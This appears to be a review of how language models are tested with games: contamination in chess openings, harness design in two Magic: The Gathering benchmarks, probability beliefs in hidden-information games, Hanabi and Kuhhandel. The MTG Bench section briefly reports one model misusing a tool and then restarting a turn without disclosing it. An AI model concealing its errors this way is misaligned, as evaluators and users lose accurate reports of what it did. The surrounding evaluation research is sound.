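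Chess has no shuffle and no hidden information. Every game starts from the same position, so models that rely on remembered openings can keep playing the same well-documented moves. At Kaggle's exhibition tournament in August 2025, for example, almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, in which White advances the king's pawn and Black replies with the pawn in front of the queen's bishop. The Spectator's *llm chess* attributed this to how much people write about that opening.

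Kaggle responded with a variant called Chess Openings. As Joshi describes it, each game starts from one of the twenty most popular pairs of first moves on the chess website Lichess. The games are more varied but still largely familiar, because popular openings are also the best documented. As in standard chess, the models reach unrecorded positions only later in the game. General chess knowledge remains useful in those positions too. Kelly reports that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 models, then at the top of the chess leaderboard, drew on familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety.

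In a card game such as poker, which Kaggle also uses for a contest, the shuffle provides this variety by itself. But a new deal, like a forced opening, leaves the general strategy the same. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) makes stronger changes by using Chess960, which puts the pieces on the back row in random order, and Horde, in which White has only pawns. Both keep most of the rules of chess but make standard openings useless.

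### How obscurity wears off

Choosing a game that models are unlikely to know is less work than inventing one. Earthborne Rangers has a small following, and Slay the Spire 2 is recent, so players have had less time to write about it than about the original. Such games become more familiar to models over time, because players publish guides and recordings and developers train later models on them. The games' own files can end up in training data too. AlRashed and colleagues found Zork and other text adventures in C4, a large public collection of web text used for training.

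Evaluations add to this material. Kaggle advertises "livestreamed and replayable match-ups" in its description of Game Arena, quoted in the forum thread *Chess Discussions*. This hardly matters for chess, since millions of games are already online. For an obscure card game, a few thousand transcripts might be a large share of the online material on how to play it, and in the SmolLM3 experiment 2,000 records of competent play were enough to nearly double a small model's win rate. Research papers can also make a game's rules public. Joshi chose an invented chess variant partly to resist contamination, then printed its rules in an appendix so that readers could check the work. *GENSTRAT* likewise prints the complete rulebook of the eight-card game.

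Test prompts are a less visible way for a game to leak into training data. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the provider all the game information the model needs. AlRashed and colleagues sent TCG-Bench's private card descriptions to the companies behind GPT, Gemini and Grok, but their threat model doesn't mention model providers. Whether these prompts reach a training set depends on the provider's terms and whether the provider follows them. AlRashed and colleagues report no such leak, but an outsider would have trouble detecting one. Testers can avoid this risk by running open models on their own machines.

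Paradigm's *Train a Chess Engine*, a contest for small chess-playing neural networks, protects its test more strictly. The organisers freeze the entries before drawing the test positions, and they don't publish replays of the private games. This stops entrants from training on the test, but it also stops outsiders from checking the games for mistakes. A tester of a commercial language model has less control, because the provider keeps the model and can train its successor on anything it has stored from the test.

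The work needed to recover from a leak varies. *GENSTRAT* needs only a new seed. TCG-Bench needs a new set of cards, written in two languages and tested for difficulty. Only its publisher can update a commercial game, so testers who rely on one must wait for new content or switch to another game.

### Whether unfamiliarity lowers scores

These precautions matter most if models play worse in unfamiliar situations. The most direct evidence comes from chess. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 1,500 positions under the same rules and asked for one move in each. A third of the positions were well known, each occurring at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third were reached by ten random moves from each side and did not appear in the database. For the rest, a program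 placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The chess program Stockfish then measured how much each move damaged the player's position.

Play got worse as the positions became stranger. With the scattered pieces, models that used little or no reasoning played about as badly as if they had chosen legal moves at random. All the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, also proposed illegal moves much more often. Pleiss and colleagues consider this increase in illegal moves their most robust evidence, because the rules for moving are the same in every position.

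Some of the decline may occur because scattered positions are probably harder in themselves. Many pieces stand undefended, so a careless move does more damage. The player to move is also likely to be in check more often than in an opening, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal. Apart from one version of GPT-5, the recent models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning improved play, although it helped proportionally less in strange positions.

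*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises tic-tac-toe while keeping every possible line of play. One version drops the name and replaces X and O with B and W, another uses a magic square (a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals have the same sum), and another presents the game as a story. Models played 100 games of each version and did about equally well across the disguises, so they weren't relying only on remembered positions. But they often recognised the game, especially under the milder disguises, and could then have used what they remembered.

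Renaming the cards in a known game probably achieves little, because each position still has a familiar equivalent, as it did in the disguised games. A chessboard with scattered pieces has no such equivalent. Changing the payoffs or rules also changes the right answer, and this lowered some models' scores in the payoff-table tests described earlier.

*GENSTRAT* found that stronger models had a larger lead on card games less like Kuhn or Leduc poker, the opposite of what we would expect if they won by recognising poker. The pattern disappeared once the researchers took the five axes into account. Poker knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but *GENSTRAT* mostly compares models with each other, and such comparisons would not reveal a handicap that all the models shared.

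Comparing models with perfect play can reveal whether unfamiliar rules handicap all of them. The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games. Five leading models broke even against the equilibrium in those games, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In the 24 games where the researchers could score individual decisions, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's actions gave up nothing against an equilibrium opponent. The best models can evidently play a small game with unfamiliar rules well if they have time to reason.

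### Whether invented games are too simple

Near-perfect play on new games also supports the objection that invented games may be too simple to tell us much. A game of TCG-Bench lasts about twelve turns, with about three and a half legal moves per turn. The *GENSTRAT* matches needed only two or three decisions from each model, partly because the generator rejects long games. A commercial game such as Magic has thousands of cards, and its players have spent decades finding out which decisions matter. Models can also be compared with its expert players, whereas AlRashed and colleagues have not yet measured how well people play TCG-Bench.

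*GENSTRAT* replies that the generator can make harder games when the current ones become too easy, and that its ranking of models also holds in other kinds of games. To support the second claim, the researchers had ten models play six new games: three card games, a board game with fog of war, a market in which firms compete, and a contract negotiation. The rank correlation with the original leaderboard ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and was 0.95 for the six combined. LMArena, a general leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers, predicted the combined results less well, at 0.72. Most of the agreement between the original betting games and the new games remained after the researchers controlled for LMArena scores.

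This is good evidence that the betting games measure something more general than skill at betting. It is weaker evidence about models of similar ability, because the field runs from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, and models that far apart would probably finish in a similar order at many games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. The researchers leave play over several deals to future work, so it is unclear whether success at short invented games predicts success at a game that takes hundreds of decisions.

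## How the program between model and game shapes the score: two tests of Magic: The Gathering

A language model plays any game through a harness, the program between the model and the game, and the harness can determine who wins. On 5 March 2026 the chess leaderboard chessbenchllm recorded two games between Claude Opus 4.6 and an opponent that moved at random. Claude won one by checkmate in 19 moves and forfeited the other by making illegal moves. If the harness had offered only legal moves, Claude would probably have won both.

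### What a harness decides

A tester first has to choose how to write out the state of the game. Chess has two common notations, one that describes the current position and one that lists all the moves so far. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) points out that the list of moves doesn't show the board, so a model that gets only the list must work out where the pieces are now. The tester has the same choice in card games, where the harness can list the cards that are gone or leave the model to work them out from the record of play. Video games need more translation. CivBench, which appears in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, tests models in the strategy game Civilization VI and has a layer that turns the game's visual state into structured text.

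The harness may also list the legal moves. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) measured the effect of this in a newly written strategy game with no hidden information. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, first wrote their moves freely, and 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal. Three quarters of Llama's invalid moves were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, although the prompt included the rule against this. When the models instead had to choose from a numbered list of legal moves, this eliminated invalid moves, but both still lost to a player that picked from the list at random. Llama won 5 of its 50 games against this player and lost 37. One reason is that both models tended to end their turns early. They averaged less than one other action per turn, while the random player averaged 2.8.

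Giving a model a list of options can also bias its choices. In a later experiment, a Llama model chose the first option in more than 60% of its decisions, compared with about 25% if its choices had been spread evenly. Shuffling the options didn't detectably improve its win rate, so their order doesn't explain the losses.

A harness that lets a model name any move needs a rule for illegal ones. Lucca's harness ends the model's turn, so the models writing freely hardly acted and lost all their games against the random player. The harness in TCG-Bench plays a random legal move instead. A third option is to ask the model again. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the same model write a program that checks each proposed move and, if it is illegal, asks for another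 with a warning. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with this checker won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. Pro had no checker, so the result shows how much a harness can improve a model's results rather than which model plays better.

The harness also controls the model's memory of the game. It can resend the whole record of play until the record no longer fits in the model's context, the text the model can take in at once. After that, it needs a substitute, such as the model's own notes or a shorter summary of the record (compaction). Finally, the harness may provide tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to look up a card or run code. Each tool moves some of the work from the model to other software.

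Two tests of Magic: The Gathering make nearly opposite choices on several of these points.

### Mage-Bench: whole games inside a rules engine

In Magic, players use land cards to produce mana, which they spend on spells and on creatures that attack the opponent. Many cards have text that adds to the rules or overrides them. Mage-Bench uses XMage to enforce all of these rules, and XMage does so for more than 28,000 different cards, according to GregorStocks's *mage-bench*.

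The developer, who posts as GregorStocks, published the full prompt in a discussion thread. *I taught LLMs to play Magic* (GregorStocks, 2026) explains that a model calls one tool, which waits until the model has a decision to make and then returns the choices. The model answers with a second tool. When the model is choosing a card to play, the list contains only cards it can legally play with the mana it has. Another tool shows the text of any card. The models get no rulebook, because GregorStocks expects them to have learned the rules in training.

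Mage-Bench's published prompt gives models some strategy advice by telling them to play the cards they can before passing, though good players often hold a spell back for the opponent's turn. This doesn't quite match *About the Project*, which says that the prompts contain no strategy advice and that models have to work out for themselves that playing lands is a good idea. The harness also gives each model a personality for the table chat. GregorStocks meant the personality to affect only what the model wrote to other players, but small models didn't reliably keep it out of their private reasoning. A Claude Haiku model with the "worrier" personality, for example, filled its private reasoning with anxiety about what the opponent might do.

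Mage-Bench protects hidden cards by connecting each model through a client program with the same access as an ordinary human player's. A separate spectator program can see every hand and records the game for viewers. Models could still leak information through the chat, which opponents can read. GregorStocks found that models mostly used it for a running monologue, which could easily reveal their cards or plans.

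Only two-player games affect the ratings, though four-player games also appear on the site. Each model starts at 1600 points and gains or loses points according to its results. Mage-Bench's *Scoring* also describes a "blunder index". After each game, Claude Opus reviews every decision where the model had a real choice and marks mistakes as minor (1 point), moderate (2) or major (4). The index is the total divided by the number of turns, so one major blunder every ten turns gives 0.4. *About the Project* warns that this analysis is "currently pretty unreliable", though GregorStocks agreed with most of the verdicts.

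The standings for the second season, from the first half of 2026, covered 214 games and 36 models. In *LLM Benchmark Results*, GregorStocks lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 1747 points, then GPT-5.2 with 1737, GPT-5.3 Codex with 1728, Gemini 3 Pro with 1722 and DeepSeek V3.2 with 1696. If all the games had two players, each model played about twelve on average. A win over an equally rated opponent adds 16 points, so the 25-point gap between first and fourth place is less than two such wins would add, and the order at the top could easily be luck.

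The models generally played badly. In February 2026 GregorStocks thought they were probably weaker than very basic programs built from if-then rules. A former competitive player who replied in the thread had looked at several games in Legacy, one of the hardest formats, and judged the play too poor for the results to be valid. GregorStocks answered that the aim was to compare models with each other. The ratings had problems even for that purpose. Expensive models, which cost a dollar or more per game, had played few games, and GregorStocks called their ratings "artificially low".

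### MTG Bench: turns without a rules engine

MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (June 2026) has no rules engine. A server holds the deck and gives the model a few basic tools, such as drawing the top card, returning a card to the bottom and shuffling. The order of the deck therefore stays hidden until the model draws or looks at cards. The model has to manage everything else itself, including the cards in play, the mana and the effects of each spell.

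Even a common instruction can take several steps. "Scry 1" tells a player to look at the top card of the library and either leave it there or move it to the bottom. The server has no scry tool, so the model must build the effect from basic tools. "Discover" is harder because the player turns over cards from the top until a non-land card with a low enough mana value appears, takes or casts that card, and puts the others on the bottom. If the model stops after taking the card, it has changed its deck for the rest of the game.

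GPT-5.5 checks whether the simulated turns are legal and scores them. GPT-5.5 itself came first with 95.4 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 90.3 and GPT-5.4 with 88.6. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.8, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with 12.8. Except for DeepSeek's, these scores are for the medium reasoning setting. Models scored worse at lower settings, with Opus 4.8 falling to 26.6 and GPT-5.5 to 84.5.

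MTG Auto Deck links to the simulations, but its explanation of the method doesn't include the scoring formula or the number of turns behind each score, so small differences are hard to interpret. For instance, GPT-5.4 nano scored 68.2 and the larger GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.1, but this difference may be noise.

The choice of judge is another weakness. If GPT-5.5 misunderstands a card when it plays, it may well accept the same misunderstanding when it grades. Fable 5's high score suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour OpenAI's models, but GPT-5.5 could still have gained a few points. MTG Auto Deck found models much better at judging whether a turn was legal than at carrying one out, but another developer in GregorStocks's thread, who had tried something similar with a model as judge, found that the judge was also often wrong.

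Most of the published examples of failure are bookkeeping errors. Opus 4.8 wrongly returned a card to the deck and then reported the mistake. GPT-5.5 failed to put back the cards it had turned over with discover, and also reported this. Fable 5 misused a tool and then tried to restart the turn without mentioning it, which the later evaluation caught. Restarting a turn matters in a game with hidden information because the model may already have seen cards that should have stayed hidden.

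### Why a model could do well on one and badly on the other

None of these errors could happen in Mage-Bench, where XMage moves the cards. A model that can't carry out the discover mechanic correctly may still know when to use it, and only that knowledge helps it in Mage-Bench. In MTG Bench, a model could carry out every step of a turn correctly while attacking with the wrong creatures. Mage-Bench therefore measures how strong a model's strategy is compared with the other models in the pool, while MTG Bench mainly measures how accurately a model can run the game.

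The rankings fit this account but can't confirm it. Claude Opus 4.6 led Mage-Bench's second season, and the later Opus 4.8 came near the bottom of MTG Bench. One DeepSeek model was fifth in Mage-Bench, and a different one was last in MTG Bench. But MTG Bench tested none of Mage-Bench's top five models, and the Mage-Bench ratings are too close together to be strong evidence. Running the same models through both harnesses would be a much better test.

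MTG Auto Deck defends its lack of an engine by arguing that a model clever enough to play Magic well doesn't need one. It says enforcing the rules would help the weakest players but wouldn't improve the overall quality of play. Lucca's results support part of this argument, since the small models played badly even when limited to legal moves. The chess results of Lou and colleagues count against it, because most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves rather than poor strategy. An engine probably helps most when a model's strategy is better than its grasp of the rules, which may be true of Opus 4.8 at Magic.

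### Four reasons for a bad result

A model can lose a game or get a low score because it misreads the state, breaks a rule, forgets something or chooses a poor legal move. The ten-card game described earlier, in which the model holds 3, 6 and 9 and the opponent leads the 5, gives a simple example of each.

| Failure | Example | Records needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the state | The model thinks the opponent led the 10, so it throws away the 3 | The exact text sent to the model, and its reasoning |
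| Breaking a rule | The model plays the 7, which it doesn't hold | The engine's list of rejected moves |
| Forgetting | Two tricks later, the model thinks the opponent may still hold the 5 | The full input to every call, including notes and summaries |
| Choosing a poor legal move | The model plays the 9 when the 6 would win the trick | The true state and the seed, so that others can replay the position |

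A win-loss table can't distinguish between these four, and a log of moves shows only the broken rules, because the other three can produce the same move. For example, a model that plays the 9 may have misread the 5 as an 8, or it may have read everything correctly and undervalued its high card.

A fault in the harness can look like a model's mistake. In one Mage-Bench game, a Haiku model attacked with a creature called Gran-Gran, whose text makes its owner draw a card and then discard one. When the harness prompted it to discard, the model guessed that an opponent's card was responsible. GregorStocks thought a bug in the harness was a more likely cause than a misreading by the model. Finding out would require comparing the state in XMage with the text the model received. The same comparison can show whether a model forgot information or never received it.

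The causes of some failures are harder to tell apart in MTG Bench because no engine tracks the true state of the game beyond the library. When GPT-5.5 leaves cards out of the deck after a discover effect, the judge sees an illegal turn, which could mean that the model forgot the cards or didn't know the rule. In this case the model reported the mistake itself, which suggests it knew the rule.

Lucca logged every decision with the model's raw reply, then replayed 800 games through the engine and found no mismatches. Lucca discovered from the logs that the small models were ending their turns early, which the win rates alone wouldn't have shown. Even with these logs, judging whether a legal move was poor still requires a solver, a strong program or a reviewer such as Mage-Bench's Claude Opus.

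A model's written reasoning helps testers spot misreading and forgetting, but some providers hide it, and models don't always act on what they write, as when the small model reasoned that it should fold and then raised. Experiments can look for these problems without relying on written reasoning. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning that testers can switch on or off. If a model improves greatly when the harness gives it an accurate description of the state, misreading was probably lowering its score. If a reliable record of earlier play helps more, the problem was probably memory.

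### One plain harness or each model's best

Testers disagree about whether to give all models the same simple harness or to let each use the one that suits it best. This decision can affect scores more than the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover. With ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. With a harness that used OpenAI's own compaction and preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls, it scored up to 99.9%. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

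The case for a plain harness is that it tests every model under the same conditions. ARC Prize argues that its standard version contains all the information a player needs, and that a future system with general human-level ability should succeed with it. Outsiders can also read the notes, but not the reasoning that the provider's system preserves. However, the same conditions may not suit every model equally well. If a developer has trained a model to work with a particular form of compaction, removing that compaction may hide abilities the model has in normal use.

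This is the main argument for the provider's own harness, which was also cheaper for Astra at every reasoning setting. On the tasks that Astra solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) with the provider's harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels the conditions.

Epoch AI faced the same choice with Earthborne Rangers, where compaction settings can shift some models' scores by one to three objectives out of 21. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, recommended a single compaction method for all models. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI calls the suggestion compelling but declines it, because people who use these models for long tasks would normally have the provider's own method.

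Mage-Bench runs every model in the same tool-calling loop, while in MTG Bench, OpenAI and Anthropic run the loop for their own models. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could therefore come from the providers' software. That software is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since Fable 5, also an Anthropic model, scored 50 points more than Opus 4.8.

Letting each model use its best harness also raises the question of how much the harness may do. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that played 16 one-player games without calling a model. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, while GPT-5.2, choosing its own moves at a high reasoning setting, earned 0.844. This is an achievement by Flash in programming rather than in play. In another of ARC Prize's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those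 results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

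## Inferring hidden cards and other players' intentions

Even when a harness shows the game accurately and offers only legal moves, the player still has to reason about what it can't see. A good player assigns a probability to each hidden possibility, updates those probabilities after every action, and picks the move with the best average result.

### From a bet to a belief

Suppose a poker opponent has a strong hand with probability 0.3, and bets 90% of the time when strong and 30% of the time when weak. Over 100 such hands, they are strong in 30 and bet 27 of them, and weak in 70 and bet 21 of those. They are strong in 27 of the 48 hands they bet, so a bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 0.3 to 27/48, or about 0.56. A check would lower it to 3/52, or about 0.06.

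Now suppose the pot holds 100, the opponent bets 50, and the player's hand beats every weak hand but no strong one. Calling costs 50 and wins 150 if the opponent's hand is weak. With a 0.5625 chance that it is strong and no betting to come, calling gains 0.4375 × 150 − 0.5625 × 50 = 37.5 on average. The player should call whenever the chance of a strong hand is below 0.75. A player who ignored the bet and still put that chance at 0.3 would wrongly expect to gain 90, but would also call.

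The error can matter a round later. Suppose the opponent has the same habits in the next round and again bets half the pot, this time 100 into 200. The second bet raises the probability that the opponent has a strong hand to 27/34, about 0.79, and calling would lose about 18 on average. A player who had forgotten the first bet would estimate 0.5625 again and call.

Real poker has many more possible hands than "strong" and "weak". *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes a poker player's belief as a range, which gives a probability for each hand the opponent might hold. A program can maintain a range mechanically. Patrick, the poker program in *Playing the Player* (2025), starts with a range based on the type of opponent and the situation before the flop. After each action, it reshapes the range with a fixed template, then calculates the chance that its own hand is beaten.

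The player also has to estimate the 90% and 30% in the example. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes programs that keep a library of possible strategies and work out which ones best explain the opponent's play. Another method estimates the strategy directly, but it is only guaranteed to find the right one if play reaches each of the opponent's information sets infinitely often and no other strategy would produce the same observed play. A few dozen hands against a new opponent are far too few to come close to the first condition.

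### Asking a model what it believes

A tester can check whether a language model does any of this well by asking for its probabilities and comparing them with the truth. Joshi did this with the secret-king variant of chess described earlier, in which a player wins by capturing whichever enemy piece currently counts as the king. Players can first switch their own king on their fourth turn, and again after 15 more moves.

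On every turn, the model returned a move and a list of squares where the enemy king might be, with a probability for each. The remaining probability went to "some other piece". The opponent was a simple program with a fixed policy.

Joshi scored these beliefs with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better. A model that gives a square a probability of 0.7 and is wrong scores 0.49. The baseline spread probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces. With ten pieces left, it gives each square 0.1 and scores only 0.01 when it is wrong.

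The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made 62 captures after estimating at least a 50% chance that the piece was the king. It was right once. A well-calibrated model would have been right about 31 times or more. Over all captures, Gemini's Brier score was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 for an even spread of probability.

Scoring only captures makes the model look worse, however. Taking the real king ends the game, so a game can contain many wrong captures but only one right one, and pieces that are easy to take are seldom the king. The even spread scores well on captures partly because it rarely gives any piece a high probability. So Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn after the king could first have moved. The model still did worse than the even spread, by 0.059 in one batch of games and 0.070 in another.

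No method that Joshi tried reliably beat an even spread of probabilities against this opponent, not even a purpose-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state. The opponent moved its king at nearly random times, which nobody could predict. The model's mistake was therefore to make confident predictions when it should have spread its probabilities widely.

Four other configurations did better on confident captures:

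| Model | Correct confident captures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 4,096-token limit | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 16,384-token limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% |

With samples this small, only the top and bottom rows clearly differ. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had also come last of 15 models on a general test of confidence. Joshi argues that the problem is more specific than overconfidence in general, because confident captures accounted for about 99% of the gap between the model and the even spread. The argument is weak because squaring the errors gives confident mistakes most of the weight for any overconfident model.

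The model gave its beliefs in a usable form less often as games went on. Over its first 25 moves, 85.6% of its replies contained a usable move and a usable set of probabilities, but over the next 25 only 47.8% did. When Joshi removed the secret king and asked for the same kind of reply in ordinary chess, the rate fell from 85.8% to 65.7%. Game length therefore explains much of the decline, and hidden information probably explains some of the rest.

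### Why win rates can't show this

In one of Joshi's games, the model put a 70% probability on the hidden king being on one square, 20% on another and nothing on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the king, so the model won. A table of results would count this as a success, even though the model had inferred the king's location incorrectly.

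This mismatch recurred. In 91 captures, the model had named at least two candidate squares on the same turn, and it captured on one of them 26.4% of the time, compared with about 29% expected by chance. The model's moves seem to have had little to do with its stated beliefs.

More generally, different beliefs can lead to the same action. In the poker example, every belief below 0.75 leads to a call, so the call doesn't show whether the player reasoned carefully or ignored the bet. Over many games, bad beliefs should lower a player's win rate, but the win rate also depends on luck, tactical skill and the opponent's mistakes.

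Other common measures, such as move legality and cost, can mislead too. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V4 Flash made only legal moves in Joshi's game and cost about 1/28 as much to run as with reasoning on. But only 3.8% of its replies included a usable set of beliefs. Joshi calls this the worst belief quality tested, although badly formatted beliefs aren't necessarily wrong.

A model may also have worked out more than its stated beliefs show. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three open models on several games, including a version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict an opponent's hidden card from a language model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the language models' own answers about the card.

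These internal beliefs got worse as play continued. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' changes in belief and the changes that probability theory requires. In the poker game, it fell below half its initial value by the third turn. The later changes also tended to be too small, as if the models had stopped taking new bets into account.

The models also often failed to act on good beliefs. In simple two-choice games, the best reply to a model's own internal belief would have earned more than its actual play in about 95% of games. One cause was a preference for whichever action was labeled "A". The prompt in these games asked for a single letter, so the models could not reason in writing, and the three models are fairly weak by current standards. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared with two choices but returned with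 three.

### Hanabi, where partners see your cards

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to share hidden information, unlike in poker, where they conceal it. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and together they build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. A player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The team has eight tokens, which it can regain by discarding, and loses the game after three wrong plays.

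Hints are scarce, so players have to infer more from them than their literal content. At the start, when every stack is empty, a player who learns that a card is a 1 can safely play it. Later, a partner who points out a single card may mean "play this" or "keep this".

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size, with the same seeds for every model. The researchers compared three harnesses, which they named after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

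- **Watson** shows the basic state of the game, the other players' cards and the hints that each player has received.
- **Sherlock** adds the game engine's list of what each card could still be, along with strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities.
- **Mycroft** removes the engine's help. The model sees the previous turn's state and its own notes from that turn, and has to keep track of what everyone knows.

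Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 in Watson, and the others scored below 10. Sherlock raised the scores of nearly all the reasoning models, by an average of 2.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.6 for o4-mini. It lowered the scores of nearly all the others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost about four points. Grok-3-mini and o3 had the best results. Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games, and o3 was slightly better with two players.

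Ramesh and colleagues compared these scores with 80,699 games that people logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The best models scored about the same as the bottom quarter of those games. Specialised programs that search through possible moves score above 23 when they play with copies of themselves.

All four models tested without the engine's help in keeping track of the game scored lower. Compared with Sherlock, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini lost 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. A judge model compared o4-mini's and Grok-3-mini's notes with the engine's record and found frequent errors in both, though Grok-3-mini's notes were much better. Some models also made mistakes unrelated to their partners, such as playing a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2 because they thought it would add three points.

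Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Training it to imitate transcripts of o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about a fifth. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices, worked much better. For this, they used about 6,000 decisions from o3's games, for which a judge model had rated every legal move, and tested the trained model on seeds that were not in the training data. The table shows average scores over all team sizes. Some are approximate because they are calculated from reported differences.

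| Model | With the engine's deductions (Sherlock) | With its own notes (Mycroft) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| o4-mini | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.1 | – |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In one, ten copies of a model each propose a number, the numbers must add up to a hidden target, and the group learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The trained model won about 72% of these games, up from 61%. Its accuracy on questions about events in the longest texts tested rose from 37.2% to 43.6%. A small gain in following instructions was within the margin of error, and its results on a mathematics contest barely changed.

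These gains don't show that the model got better at understanding partners. In the number game, the copies can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many players there are, so they might win more often just by adjusting their guesses more steadily after each "too high" or "too low".

### Cattle Trade and its scripted players

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests how language models handle hidden information in a competitive setting. The benchmark is based on the card game Kuhhandel, in which four players collect sets of four matching animals over 50 to 60 turns. A player's score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. A set of horses alone earns 1,000 points, but a set of horses and a set of donkeys together earn (1,000 + 500) × 2 = 3,000.

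On each turn, a player can auction the top card of the deck or challenge an opponent who owns the same kind of animal. In an auction, the auctioneer either sells to the highest bidder or pays that bidder the same amount and keeps the card. In a challenge, the player offers some money cards face down. The opponent can accept without looking and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth zero, so an offer of three cards may be worth nothing. Such a bluff succeeds only if the opponent accepts it, since any counteroffer with real money beats it.

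Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three scripted programs. Of the programs, TrackerAgent records everything that players can observe, estimates how much money each opponent has, and bids just above that. SetRaceAgent goes after nearly complete sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. The table covers 98 of the games. The rating comes from TrueSkill, a system that estimates playing strength from the order in which players finish.

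| Player | Rating | Share of its offers worth nothing | Share of hidden offers it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 8.8% | 36.3% |
| TrackerAgent (script) | 28.7 | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 7.0% | 32.1% |
| SetRaceAgent (script) | 27.3 | 23.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 15.7% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 17.0% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 15.2% | 28.6% |
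| EconomyAgent (script) | 22.1 | 30.6% | 14.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 15.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 25.7% | 51.1% |

TrackerAgent rated above six of the seven models and SetRaceAgent above five, though the margins of error at the top overlap. Separate games put one model against three scripts, so a model that played as well as the scripts would win about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% of these games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50%, but DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 each won less than 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none.

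Players that bluffed more often didn't reliably win more. The weaker models lost largely because they managed their money poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid money it didn't have more often than any other player, and it once challenged an opponent when it had no money cards left, so a counteroffer of 10 was enough to beat it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which ran at low reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Müller and Müller say that no model matched TrackerAgent's card counting despite receiving the same information. But TrackerAgent had a perfect record and exact arithmetic, while the harness showed each model only about the last ten events, plus notes of up to roughly 300 tokens. Stronger models with better memory might well beat all three scripts.

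### Theory of mind, or counting and habit

Researchers often say that games like these test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. First-order theory of mind concerns what another player thinks, and second-order concerns what that player thinks someone else thinks. Good play may have a simpler explanation, since players can also do well by counting cards and following fixed habits.

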